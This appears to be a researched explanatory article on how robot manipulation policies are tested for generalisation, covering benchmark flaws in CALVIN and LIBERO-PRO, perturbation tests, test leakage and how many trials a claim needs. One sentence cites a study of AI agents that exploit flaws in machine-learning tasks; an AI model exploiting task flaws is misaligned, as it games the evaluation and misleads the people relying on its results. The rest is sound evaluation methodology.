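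Later tests with broader policies found lower success rates. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated pick-and-place test that separates new objects from new environments. Its best-performing version succeeded in 98% of runs with familiar objects, 84% with new objects, and 58% when the environment was new as well. For π0.5 the figures were 84%, 70% and 50%. New objects lowered each policy's success rate by 14 points, and new environments lowered it by a further 26 and 20 points respectively. The test had no control trained in the new environments, so some of that further drop could have occurred because those rooms were harder.

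*LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots that move around while handling objects. XR-1, the best of them on unseen tasks, scored 80.2% on training tasks but only 25.2% on unseen ones. The best average in unseen scenes was 15.5%, but those tests also changed the task, so unfamiliar surroundings may account for only part of the failure. SmolVLA beat PRTS on training tasks but lost to it on unseen ones, so success on training tasks did not reliably predict how the policies would rank on unseen tasks.

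Few research teams can visit hundreds of homes. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 2,500 simulated kitchens, so researchers can vary the number of training environments over a much wider range.

### A held-out scene with fixed blocks

Researchers who work in simulation often use a ready-made split. CALVIN, a popular benchmark, has four tabletop scenes. In its most common version, a policy trains in scenes A, B and C and then attempts 1,000 chains of five tasks in scene D. The score is the average number of tasks completed per chain. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) raised one VLA's score from 4.42 to 4.53 out of 5, which might suggest that policies have almost mastered new scenes.

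*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in this split. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test in scene D always starts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting places from the training range and changed nothing else. The score of X-VLA, a recent policy, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, lost 0.75 and 0.50.

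The new starting places were no further from the training data than the official ones, so weak generalisation can't explain the drop. (Benchmarks such as LIBERO-PRO do change scenes beyond the training range.) Jiang and colleagues conclude that policies have overfitted to the narrow conditions of the official test. The official places may also be easier than average. Either way, the official score overstates how well these policies work in scene D. Drawing new task sequences changed scores by at most 0.11, so the policies had apparently not adapted to the sequences in the test.

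### How a held-out test stops being held out

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit flaws in machine-learning tasks, describes three ways a test can leak into a model's development. Samples from one source can end up in both training and test data, as when a developer records a hundred runs in one kitchen and splits them at random. Test samples can nearly duplicate training samples, as with two flats with identical fitted kitchens. Developers can also use the same test repeatedly while they improve the model.

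Outsiders often cannot check whether a large VLA's pretraining data overlaps with the test tasks. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 such models and could not rule out overlap. It froze the models before the first round of tests, which prevents new leaks but does not remove any earlier ones. For later fine-tuning, it split the scenarios so that the training and test sets shared no tasks or scene layouts.

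Developers who control their own data can report how their training and test data overlap. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) gives its pretraining and test tasks different identifiers, but reports that three test instructions also appear in 22 of the 5,000 pretraining demonstrations. It also reports that pretraining and testing use the same robot, rendering software and object library. The test therefore covers new tasks and object placements, but not a new robot or unfamiliar kinds of object.

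A developer can also collect training data in situations close to those in the test. SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, does not restrict training data. The policies it tests usually learn from real-world demonstrations, so a high score looks like generalisation from the real world to the simulator. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator, close to the official test situations, and trained a small separate policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 runs, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which is about 40 times larger and had broad pretraining. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a policy generalises or was trained on situations close to the test, so a comparison needs either a restriction on training data or a full description of it.

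Repeated testing inflates scores even when no test data enter the training set. Suppose a developer has ten saved versions of a policy, each with a true success probability of 50%, and runs each one 20 times in the test kitchen. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the policy's success probability by about 17 percentage points. A fair procedure would choose the version in one kitchen and run the reported test in another.

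Choosing the test scenes in advance also prevents the tester from quietly dropping scenes where the policy does badly. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) fixes a list of 90 real-world scenes for a low-cost arm, 50 within the range of the training data and 40 beyond it, with reference images so that other laboratories can reproduce them. A public list makes results comparable, but developers can still tune their policies to it.

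Outside testers make it harder to tune a policy to the test environment, especially if they keep their rooms and objects private until the policy is final. For *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), three outside institutions independently evaluated policies that pick up objects and open and close things. In the main tests of new environments, a person told the policy where to make contact with the object. The scores therefore measure how well the policy carries out the movement in a new place, but not whether the robot could have found where to make contact by itself.

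Sometimes researchers choose a test because the policy can already do it. Gao and colleagues say that they adjusted the sink scene until the released version of OpenVLA performed reasonably well on the carrot and knife tasks. This was reasonable because if a policy fails the base task, researchers can't learn how changing the task affects its performance. But it means the 85% success rate on base tasks was measured in a favourable scene, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate at a randomly chosen sink.

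In the simplest cases, a tester can measure how far a test lies from the training data. Cowling did this for the arm that picked up a green ball, using camera images to locate the ball at the start of every demonstration and in ten test layouts. For policies trained on 12 demonstrations, the test positions were a median of 25 mm from the nearest training position. For policies trained on 200, the median was 5 mm, and every test position was within 11 mm of a training position. The same ten layouts were therefore a much easier test of handling new ball positions for policies trained on more data.

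The two layouts with the lowest success rates, 22% and 25%, were also the furthest from the 12-demonstration training set, at 60 and 38 mm. Greater distance was most clearly associated with failure among policies trained on 12 demonstrations (rank correlation with success −0.53), and the relationship disappeared among those trained on 200. Ten layouts are too few to establish the effect, and in the hardest one the ball was partly outside the camera's view, which may also have contributed to the failures.

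Differences in position can be measured in millimetres, but there is no obvious unit for how much two rooms or two instructions differ. Gao and colleagues suggest using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to images or sentences so that similar ones get similar numbers. They leave it to future work to test whether distances between embeddings predict when a policy will fail.

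## How far can a scene change before a trained policy fails?

There is no agreed way to measure how much two kitchens differ, but a tester can change one feature of a single kitchen by a known amount. Perturbation tests do this in steps. For the mug robot, the tester first runs the policy in the ordinary scene to get a baseline. The tester then moves the mug 5 cm, keeping everything else the same, and runs the policy again, then tries 10 cm, 15 cm and so on until the policy fails. Plotting success against distance shows where failures start and how quickly they become more common, which a single test at 10 cm would not show.

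The tester then returns to the baseline and does the same with another feature, such as the brightness of the light. It makes sense to test combinations last, because the separate results can be used to predict the combined effect. Suppose success falls from 90% to 81% in dim light, and from 90% to 72% with the mug moved. The policy has kept 90% of its successes in dim light and 80% with the mug moved. If the two changes act independently, its success rate with both should be 90% × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A much lower rate would mean that each change does more harm when the other is present, perhaps because the policy can find a moved mug only in good light.

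### Why a high score on LIBERO says little

Developers of VLAs often report scores on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. The usual tests cover four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10. Recent models succeed in well over 90% of runs.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests a policy on the tasks it was trained on, with the same instructions, surroundings, objects and rules for judging success. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A LIBERO score therefore shows how well a policy repeats its training tasks, and is almost no evidence of robustness or generalisation.

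Their own benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes one of five things: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, compare scores from its public leaderboard with those of RageVLA, a policy they developed at the company ragento.ai. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the success rates are:

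| What changes | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Positions (objects trade places) | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Task | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings (a different table) | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all five | 52% | 53% | 72% |

π0.5 and OpenVLA both succeed about half the time overall, but π0.5 averages only 11% on the position and task tests, and OpenVLA fails all of them. Both score much higher on the appearance and wording tests, which leave the layout and goal unchanged. A policy that repeated its training movements could do well on those two tests, and perfect scores on them would give it an average of 40% even if it failed everything else.

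The average also makes RageVLA look better all round, but RageVLA performs worse than the other two when the appearance of objects changes. Singh and Kanjilal attribute this weakness to their training data, which varied positions, surroundings and wording but never colours or textures.

Even the average for one kind of change can mislead. OpenVLA averages 68% in new surroundings, but it scores 85% to 98% on three groups of tasks and 0% on the fourth. Some entries on the leaderboard have no scores for surroundings, so their overall averages cover only four kinds of change and are not comparable with the rest.

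### Success against distance

In the leaderboard's position test, objects trade places, so the size of the change depends on where they happened to be standing. LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded test for the Object group, in which the robot has to pick up an item and put it in a basket. The item starts 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 cm from its usual place, along one of two directions across the table (x and y). Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 and RageVLA through this test with the same software, for 200 runs at each distance:

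| Distance moved | π0.5, along x | π0.5, along y | RageVLA, along x | RageVLA, along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26% |

With the item in its usual place, π0.5 is the better policy. It loses that lead by 7 cm, and by 28 cm along x it succeeds about an eighth as often as RageVLA. Reading between the rows, π0.5 drops to 50% success at roughly 16 or 17 cm. That distance is a more useful summary than an average over all the rows, because a tester can compare it with how far people actually move things in a kitchen. Direction matters as well. At 21 cm, π0.5 succeeds about twice as often along x as along y. (RageVLA's slight improvement between 14 and 21 cm along x is five runs out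 of 200, which could easily be chance.)

RageVLA's flatter curve comes at least partly from its training data. Singh and Kanjilal cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, such as grasping and placing, and linked each phase to the object it acts on. A program then put the objects in new places and moved the gripper's path with them:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose.

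A pose is a position and an orientation. The formula keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the object, wherever the object goes. The program replayed each new trajectory in the simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded. This turned 6,500 human demonstrations into 132,610 training trajectories, most with objects scattered anywhere within the arm's reach.

An item 28 cm from its usual place is therefore within RageVLA's training distribution but outside that of π0.5, which had trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, where the item hardly moves. RageVLA also has a different design, with a separate module that supplies a list of objects and their positions, and Singh and Kanjilal acknowledge that they did not measure how much the data and the design each contributed. Training π0.5 on the rearranged demonstrations would help to separate the two effects.

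RageVLA would be harder to use in a real kitchen because its object finder learned from exact positions from the simulator, needs the camera's position, and recognises only the objects in LIBERO.

### Faults in the test itself

The test setup caused some of RageVLA's failures at the largest distances. When the item moves 35 cm along x, it starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. At 28 cm along y, one task's file leaves the basket off the table. At 35 cm, four files do so and a fifth fails to load. Leaving out these runs raises RageVLA's success at 35 cm from 44.5% to 83% along x, and from 26% to 52% along y. Most of the sudden drop at the end of its x curve was therefore an artefact of the setup. π0.5's success stays at zero with or without these runs.

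Singh and Kanjilal classed an item as out of reach if it started more than 85.5 cm from the robot's base. Judging by their figures, RageVLA still succeeded in six of the 100 runs they had ruled out, so this cut-off was slightly too strict. A safer check is to have a person steer the robot through the task in each changed scene before testing any policy there.

The test of new surroundings moves each task to a living-room table, but five of the LIBERO-10 tasks already take place there, so half of that group does not change. LIBERO-PRO also supplies no ready-made files for this test, so Singh and Kanjilal had to generate their own.

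The most serious fault is that testers who use the benchmark's loading code give the policy the old instruction. LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside each task file but leaves the file's name unchanged, and the code takes the instruction from the name. As a result, the wording test changes nothing, and in the task test the policy receives the old goal and fails unless it happens to achieve the new one.

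Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5, posted on the benchmark's issue tracker, that compared the two ways of loading instructions. With the correct instructions, success on the task test rose from 4% to 26%, while success on the wording test stayed at 96%. With the old instructions, the overall average was 54%, close to the leaderboard's 53%. This suggests that the leaderboard run also used the old instructions, but Singh and Kanjilal could not confirm this and did not repeat the re-evaluation.

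Replacing π0.5's leaderboard score of 1% on the task test with 26% raises its average on the position and task tests from 11% to 23%, and its overall average from 53% to 58%. It also halves RageVLA's lead on the task test. π0.5 is slightly ahead in two of the four groups, Goal (22% to 20%) and Spatial (53% to 51%), so RageVLA's remaining lead comes from the other two.

### Have the policies memorised their movements?

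Zhou and colleagues conclude that VLAs depend on "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". The evidence is strong for OpenVLA. It never succeeded after objects had swapped places, and the researchers saw arms reach for where an object used to be.

This conclusion is too strong for π0.5. A gripper replaying a memorised path would miss an item that had moved 14 cm, yet π0.5 still succeeded in about 60% of those runs, so it must have been using its cameras to find the item. It also achieved some new goals when given the right instruction. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that π0.5's success depends heavily on how close an object is to its position in training, and ordinary LIBERO scores don't show this.

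Failure when the target is far from its training positions doesn't prove memorisation either, because a policy might locate the target correctly but never have learned to reach that part of the table. In the leaderboard's position test, another object also takes the target's old place, so a policy that relies even partly on location may pick up the wrong thing. Success rates can't separate these explanations, but tests that remove the target or scramble the instruction come closer.

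### Cameras, lighting and the wording of instructions

Another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, covers more of the things that change in everyday use. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe it as 10,030 test cases covering seven kinds of change, for policies trained only on standard LIBERO. In their comparison, success ranged from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 77.3% for their own policy, FlowMem. They did not include π0.5, which scores 84.6% according to figures quoted by Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

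Tsagkas and colleagues break the scores down by type of change for π0.5, an older design called OTTER and their own policy, w²VLA:

| What changes | π0.5 | OTTER | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 77.2% | 88.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 72.0% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 76.6% | 47.6% | 59.9% |
| Wording | 86.5% | 20.6% | 88.6% |
| Lighting | 96.1% | 70.8% | 87.0% |
| Background | 95.2% | 68.6% | 87.5% |
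| Image noise | 86.7% | 60.4% | 88.1% |
| Object layout | 86.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% |
| All changes | 84.6% | 51.4% | 69.7% |

w²VLA scores 69.7% overall but almost always fails when the camera moves. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that their policy marks where the target appears in the image and learns which arm movement goes with each part of the image. After the camera moves, the same part of the image shows a different part of the table, so the arm goes to the wrong place. Knocking the camera while wiping the counter could cause this failure.

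w²VLA's performance did not drop when instructions were reworded, because a separate language model translates each instruction into a fixed command. The policy receives the same command as before, so the score measures the language model's robustness rather than the policy's. The simulator also gave w²VLA the outlines of the objects, which a real robot would have to work out for itself.

π0.5 succeeds in 86% of runs when LIBERO-Plus changes the layout, but in only 21% when LIBERO-PRO swaps objects' positions. Both results could be described as robustness to layout, so the phrase means little unless the tester also gives the kind and size of the change.

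### The best policy depends on how severe the change is

When testers are choosing between policies, a mild perturbation test can lead them to the wrong one. *LocoManiLab*, the comparison of twelve policies for humanoid robots, tested each policy on its training tasks under three levels of visual change. Low changed textures and lighting. Mid also changed the camera and how materials reflect light, and High added distracting objects, lens distortion and a different robot colour. Each perturbed run used the same random seed for starting positions as a run without visual changes, so differences in starting position should not distort the comparison.

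Averaging over 50 short tasks and 50 multi-step ones, with 20 runs of each, gives these success rates for the four leading policies:

| Policy | No visual change | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80% | 81% | 72% | 55% |
| DM0.5 | 78% | 75% | 73% | 63% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 64% | 61% | 56% |

XR-1 leads when the changes are mild, but at the High level it falls eight points behind DM0.5 and scores about the same as π0.5. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 have similar scores in the first two columns but are 16 points apart in the last. The choice of policy could reasonably differ between a tidy laboratory and a cluttered family kitchen.

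Each level changes several things at once, so the table can't show why XR-1 lost 17 points between Mid and High. Distracting objects, lens distortion and the robot's colour all changed together, and testing each alone would find the cause. The developers also trained each policy only once, and the policies might have ranked somewhat differently after another training run.

### Pushes during a run

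The changes so far were all in place before the robot started. Disturbing the scene or the robot during a run tests whether the policy can recover from a state its own actions did not produce. Someone might nudge the arm as it reaches for the mug, or slide the mug away just before the gripper closes. Policies that output actions in chunks may respond slowly because they finish the current chunk before using new observations.

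Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on real robots in *RL-100*. Their policies first learned from about 115 human demonstrations per task, then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. For most tasks, a person provided the reward by pressing a key when the robot succeeded. The tasks included folding towels and boxes, pouring, and unscrewing a nut. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test runs under the conditions they had trained for.

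People then interfered with the robot during five tasks or stages of tasks. They pulled on the towel at two stages, dragged a block the robot was pushing, tugged and tapped a box during folding, and twisted against the robot for up to four seconds as it unscrewed the nut. Success averaged 96%, with 90% in each towel test and 100% in the others.

Lei and colleagues tested their robot under changed conditions. Without retraining, its success rate averaged 90% across six changes, which included pouring water instead of nuts (90%), pushing the block among unfamiliar objects (80%) and folding a towel of a new shape (80%). With a new container for the pouring task, the robot succeeded in only 60% of runs, even after one to three hours of further training.

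These success rates are high for real robots, but they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning made the policies robust, because Lei and colleagues give no results for imitation-only policies under the same pushes and changes. In ordinary conditions, the better of two kinds of imitation-only policy averaged 68%, so reinforcement learning clearly improved reliability there. To find out whether it also improved robustness, a tester would need to give the robot the same pushes under both policies and compare how much of its ordinary success rate each policy keeps. People can't push with exactly the same force twice, so the tester should measure the force and timing or have a machine do the pushing.

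### Does practice make a policy more robust than demonstrations do?

Practice should help a policy handle changes to a scene, because the robot makes mistakes that demonstrations leave out and can learn to recover from them. But the robot only practises in the situations its trainer sets up. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to compare practice with training on demonstrations, starting from π0.5.

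Fine-tuning π0.5 on a single demonstration of each LIBERO-10 task gave an average success rate of 33.5% from the usual starting positions. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.2%, higher than the 78.1% reached by cloning five demonstrations per task.

On three of the tasks, Kowshik and colleagues then moved and slightly rotated the objects, and added a policy cloned from all 50 demonstrations to the comparison:

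| Policy | Objects moved up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from 1 demonstration | 10.4% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 35.6% | 14.2% |
| Cloned from 50 demonstrations | 79.3% | 63.3% | 24.7% |

(These distances aren't directly comparable with those in LIBERO-PRO's graded test. Here the objects landed at random within a circle of the given radius, so the average move at the largest setting was only about 13 cm.)

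The policy cloned from 50 demonstrations was the most robust on average at every distance. But on one task, putting a black bowl in a drawer, the practised policy succeeded in 70% of runs with the bowl moved up to 10 cm, compared with 45% for the cloned one. With only three tasks, it's hard to say which result is more typical.

The practised policy stayed reliable under some other changes but not all. It succeeded 90% of the time with rephrased instructions and 82% of the time with objects that looked different, compared with 89% on the same tasks with the original objects. Kowshik and colleagues credit this mostly to what π0.5 had learned before they fine-tuned it. When two objects swapped places, however, success fell to zero on all five tasks they tested.

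At every distance, the practised policy did far better than the one-demonstration policy it grew out of, so this result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning harms robustness. The comparison with the 50-demonstration policy mixes two differences, because one policy had practised and the other had seen 50 times as many examples. The comparison lacks a policy that learns from all 50 demonstrations and then practises. RL-100's policies are closer to this, which may partly explain why they did so well, but Lei and colleagues tested different robots on different tasks with different changes.

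A further experiment suggests that the range of situations in training matters a great deal. Kowshik and colleagues let the practised policy keep training on two of the tasks without new demonstrations. They moved the objects up to 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, increasing the distance whenever the policy succeeded more than 60% of the time. On the task with two coffee pots, its success rate with objects moved up to 10 cm rose from 23% to 75%, almost equal to the 76% of the policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. On the task with tins of soup and tomato sauce, it rose from 14% to 29%, far below the cloned policy's 69%.

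RageVLA's rearranged demonstrations support the same conclusion, since they added variety without more human teaching. The number of demonstrations or practice runs is therefore a poor guide to how far a scene can change before the policy fails. For the mug robot, knowing how widely the mugs were spread over the counter during training would be more useful, and the perturbation test could begin at the edge of that area.

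## How many trials does a claim of robustness need?

*Ego Guidance* (2026), a study of whether first-person videos can help train robots, compared its new policy with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. In one test, the robot had to move a cucumber between two plates while a coloured light cycled over a dimly lit table. The new policy succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and π0.5 in 7 of 10.

This is very weak evidence that the new policy copes better with changes in lighting. Four of the 20 runs failed, one with the new policy and three with π0.5. If the two policies were equally reliable, four failures would split at least this unevenly 58% of the time. This is a p-value of 0.58 from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success counts. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

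The ranking reversed when the robot had to pass a flower from one arm to the other and put it in a vase. Under the same lighting, the new policy succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and π0.5 in 5 of 10 (p ≈ 0.35). Across both tasks, the new policy succeeded in 11 of 20 runs and π0.5 in 12 of 20.

### How the interval narrows

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a policy's true success probability. The method behind it captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. For small numbers of trials, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its own 10-trial tests:

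[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. If the cucumber policies had kept the same success rates over more trials, the results would have been:

| Trials per policy | Interval for 90% success | Interval for 70% success | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 56% to 81% | 0.02 |
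| 200 | 85% to 93% | 63% to 76% | below 0.00001 |

At 50 trials the intervals still overlap slightly, even though the test detects a difference, so overlapping intervals don't show that two policies are equally good.

For success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval from n trials extends roughly 1/√n on each side, so halving its width takes four times as many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task for claims about individual tasks, which gives an interval of about ±10 percentage points.

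The number of trials needed to compare two policies depends mostly on the gap between their success rates. If the true success rates are 90% and 70%, about 62 trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For 70% and 60%, *Physical AI* (2026) puts the number at about 356 per policy. Most published tests are far smaller. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

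### Why a drop is harder to measure than a rate

A claim of robustness is about the drop in success between normal and changed conditions. In the cucumber task, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 runs under normal light and 7 of 10 under the coloured light. The counts are the same as in the comparison between policies, so the p-value is again 0.58. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −16 to 51 percentage points, so the coloured light may have reduced the success rate substantially or not at all.

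The drop is the difference between two estimates, and the errors in both contribute to its standard error:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

When a policy succeeds about half the time, measuring its success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 trials. Measuring the drop in success rate between two conditions to the same precision takes about 192 trials in each condition, or 384 in all. Comparing the drops of two policies to that precision, to show that one is more robust, takes about 384 trials for each policy in each condition, or roughly 1,540 in all.

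Matching the starting states can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting states. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but both always succeeded from three of the states and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to get more of the easy starts, it would have looked much better than the other. Comparing the policies start by start removes that source of variation.

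A few trials can be enough to detect a large drop in success rate. After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one of the shirt policies from four of the same starting states. It failed all eight runs, although it had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those states (p ≈ 0.002).

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue in tests of generalisation. Suppose the mug robot attempts five new mugs 20 times each, always succeeding with three of them and always failing with the other two. Treating this as 60 successes in 100 independent trials gives an interval of 50% to 69%. But the robot was tested on only five new mugs and could handle three, which gives an interval of 23% to 88% for the next new mug. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather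 than the number of rollouts.

### A study with enough trials

*PhAIL* lists one recent exception to the usual practice, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025). The team tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a policy better at a single task. They pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on one task at a time, and compared them with policies trained only on that task. The comparison took 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

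On the real robots, the team grouped the rollouts into bundles in which every policy attempted the same starting scene once, in random order. Before each run, the evaluator overlaid a reference picture on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Because the policies took turns, a gradual change in daylight would affect them all about equally.

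The team ran 50 real rollouts and 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, identical random seeds gave every policy the same starts. The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, because differences are hard to see when every policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

The team used Bayesian analysis to show the uncertainty in each success rate. They first assumed that every success probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For example, the single-task policy for setting a breakfast table failed all 50 real runs. The resulting distribution is Beta(1, 51), which gives a 95% probability that the true success rate is below 5.7%.

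Comparing three policies on a task takes three pairwise tests, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. The team therefore divided the 5% error rate among the three tests (a Bonferroni correction), giving each a rate of about 1.7%. It did not correct for the number of tasks, but if two policies were equally good on all 16 simulated tasks, the tests would find only about 0.3 false differences between them on average.

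On those 16 tasks, all also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task ones on 3 in normal conditions. They did better on 10 when the team changed the lighting, cameras, colours and textures, and added distracting objects in some tasks. The fine-tuned policy was also significantly worse on one task in each condition. In normal conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down, and the robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs, much like Cowling's motionless arm. There was less evidence from real robots, where the fine-tuned policies did better in 2 of 3 comparisons in normal conditions and 2 of 5 in changed conditions.

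The team concludes that pretraining makes policies more robust. The more direct evidence for this is that the gap in overall success across the simulated tasks widened under the changed conditions. The rise from 3 wins to 10 would not be enough on its own, because a small change in the gap between two policies can push a result past the significance threshold.

The team acknowledges that its intervals leave out randomness in training. The intervals apply only to the policies tested, and training again on the same data could produce better or worse ones, as happened with Cowling's four SmolVLA policies. Suppose the success rates of policies trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing one policy, however many times, leaves an uncertainty of about ±20 points in the method's average success rate. Testing five policies reduces that to roughly ±9 points, plus the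 error from the rollouts.

After the evaluations, the team also discovered that its pretraining code had mistakenly rescaled some of the data with settings meant for a different data source. Repeating the real-robot tests would have cost too much, so the team trained a corrected model and tested it on the simulated tasks. The correction made little difference in normal conditions but improved performance under changed ones, so the original results may understate the benefit of pretraining.

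### Stopping a test early

Fifty trials per policy can be far too many when one policy is clearly better. But running ten at a time and stopping once the p-value is significant raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* by simulating equally good policies. Barnard's test, a close relative of Fisher's, exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit when they applied it repeatedly as results came in. Their alternative, STEP, allows a check after every pair of trials. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials, say 200, and an overall false-alarm rate, say 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 200 possible stopping points and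 calculates in advance how different the two policies' success counts must be to stop at each one. The overall false-alarm risk stays within 5% wherever the tester stops.

In a towel-folding test, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and a later version in 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after only 19 to 23 runs of each version, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. A policy for cleaning up spills succeeded in 80% of runs with a familiar type of towel and mug but 28% with different ones. STEP would have detected that drop after 8 to 13 runs in each condition.

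The drop was much smaller in a third test. A policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 runs when distracting objects appeared with a probability of 20%, and in 59% when the probability was 40%. The STEP result was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if those were the true success rates, a reliable decision could take up to about 500 trials per condition.

The 95% interval for the drop in the carrot result runs from −4 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with a serious loss of performance. Reporting the result as "no significant drop" could mislead readers into thinking the policy is robust, because small tests easily produce non-significant results. To support a claim of robustness, a tester should decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable, then run enough trials to rule out a larger one.

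### Partial credit

Most of the 50 runs in a hard task may be failures, and a success count treats them all alike. Partial credit gives each run a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE that can use these scores. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs,

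X ← X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the old one, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 based only on earlier runs. The tester stops and declares the new policy better if X reaches 20.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and each trial is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each win for the new policy then multiplies X by 1.5, each loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins in a row bring X to 25.6, which is past the threshold of 20 and ends the test. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The false-alarm rate therefore stays within 5% no matter how often the tester checks the results.

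When both policies fail a trial, a success count treats them as tied, but partial credit can still show which got further. Snyder and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the Toyota team's data on ten long tasks. The original comparison in simulation used up to 2,000 rollouts. STEP would have needed 1,280 with success counts, and N-SCORE 598 with partial credit. On real robots, the original comparison used up to 500 rollouts, while STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. Partial credit also separated the policies on four of the five real tasks, compared with two for success counts.

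These savings come from measuring progress instead of completion, and the policy that makes more progress may not finish the task more often. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a pancake-making policy that picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, but succeeded at the whole task in only 4. Partial scores help testers find what to fix, but they don't show how often the policy completes the task. A tester should report both measures and write the scoring rules before the first run.

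### A lower bound for a new kitchen

A household deciding whether to use the mug robot needs to know how low the success rate in its own kitchen could plausibly be, and may not care which of two policies is better. If all n trials there succeed, the 95% confidence lower bound on the success probability is 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes in ten trials give a lower bound of 74%. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 trials without a failure, and raising it to 99% takes 299.

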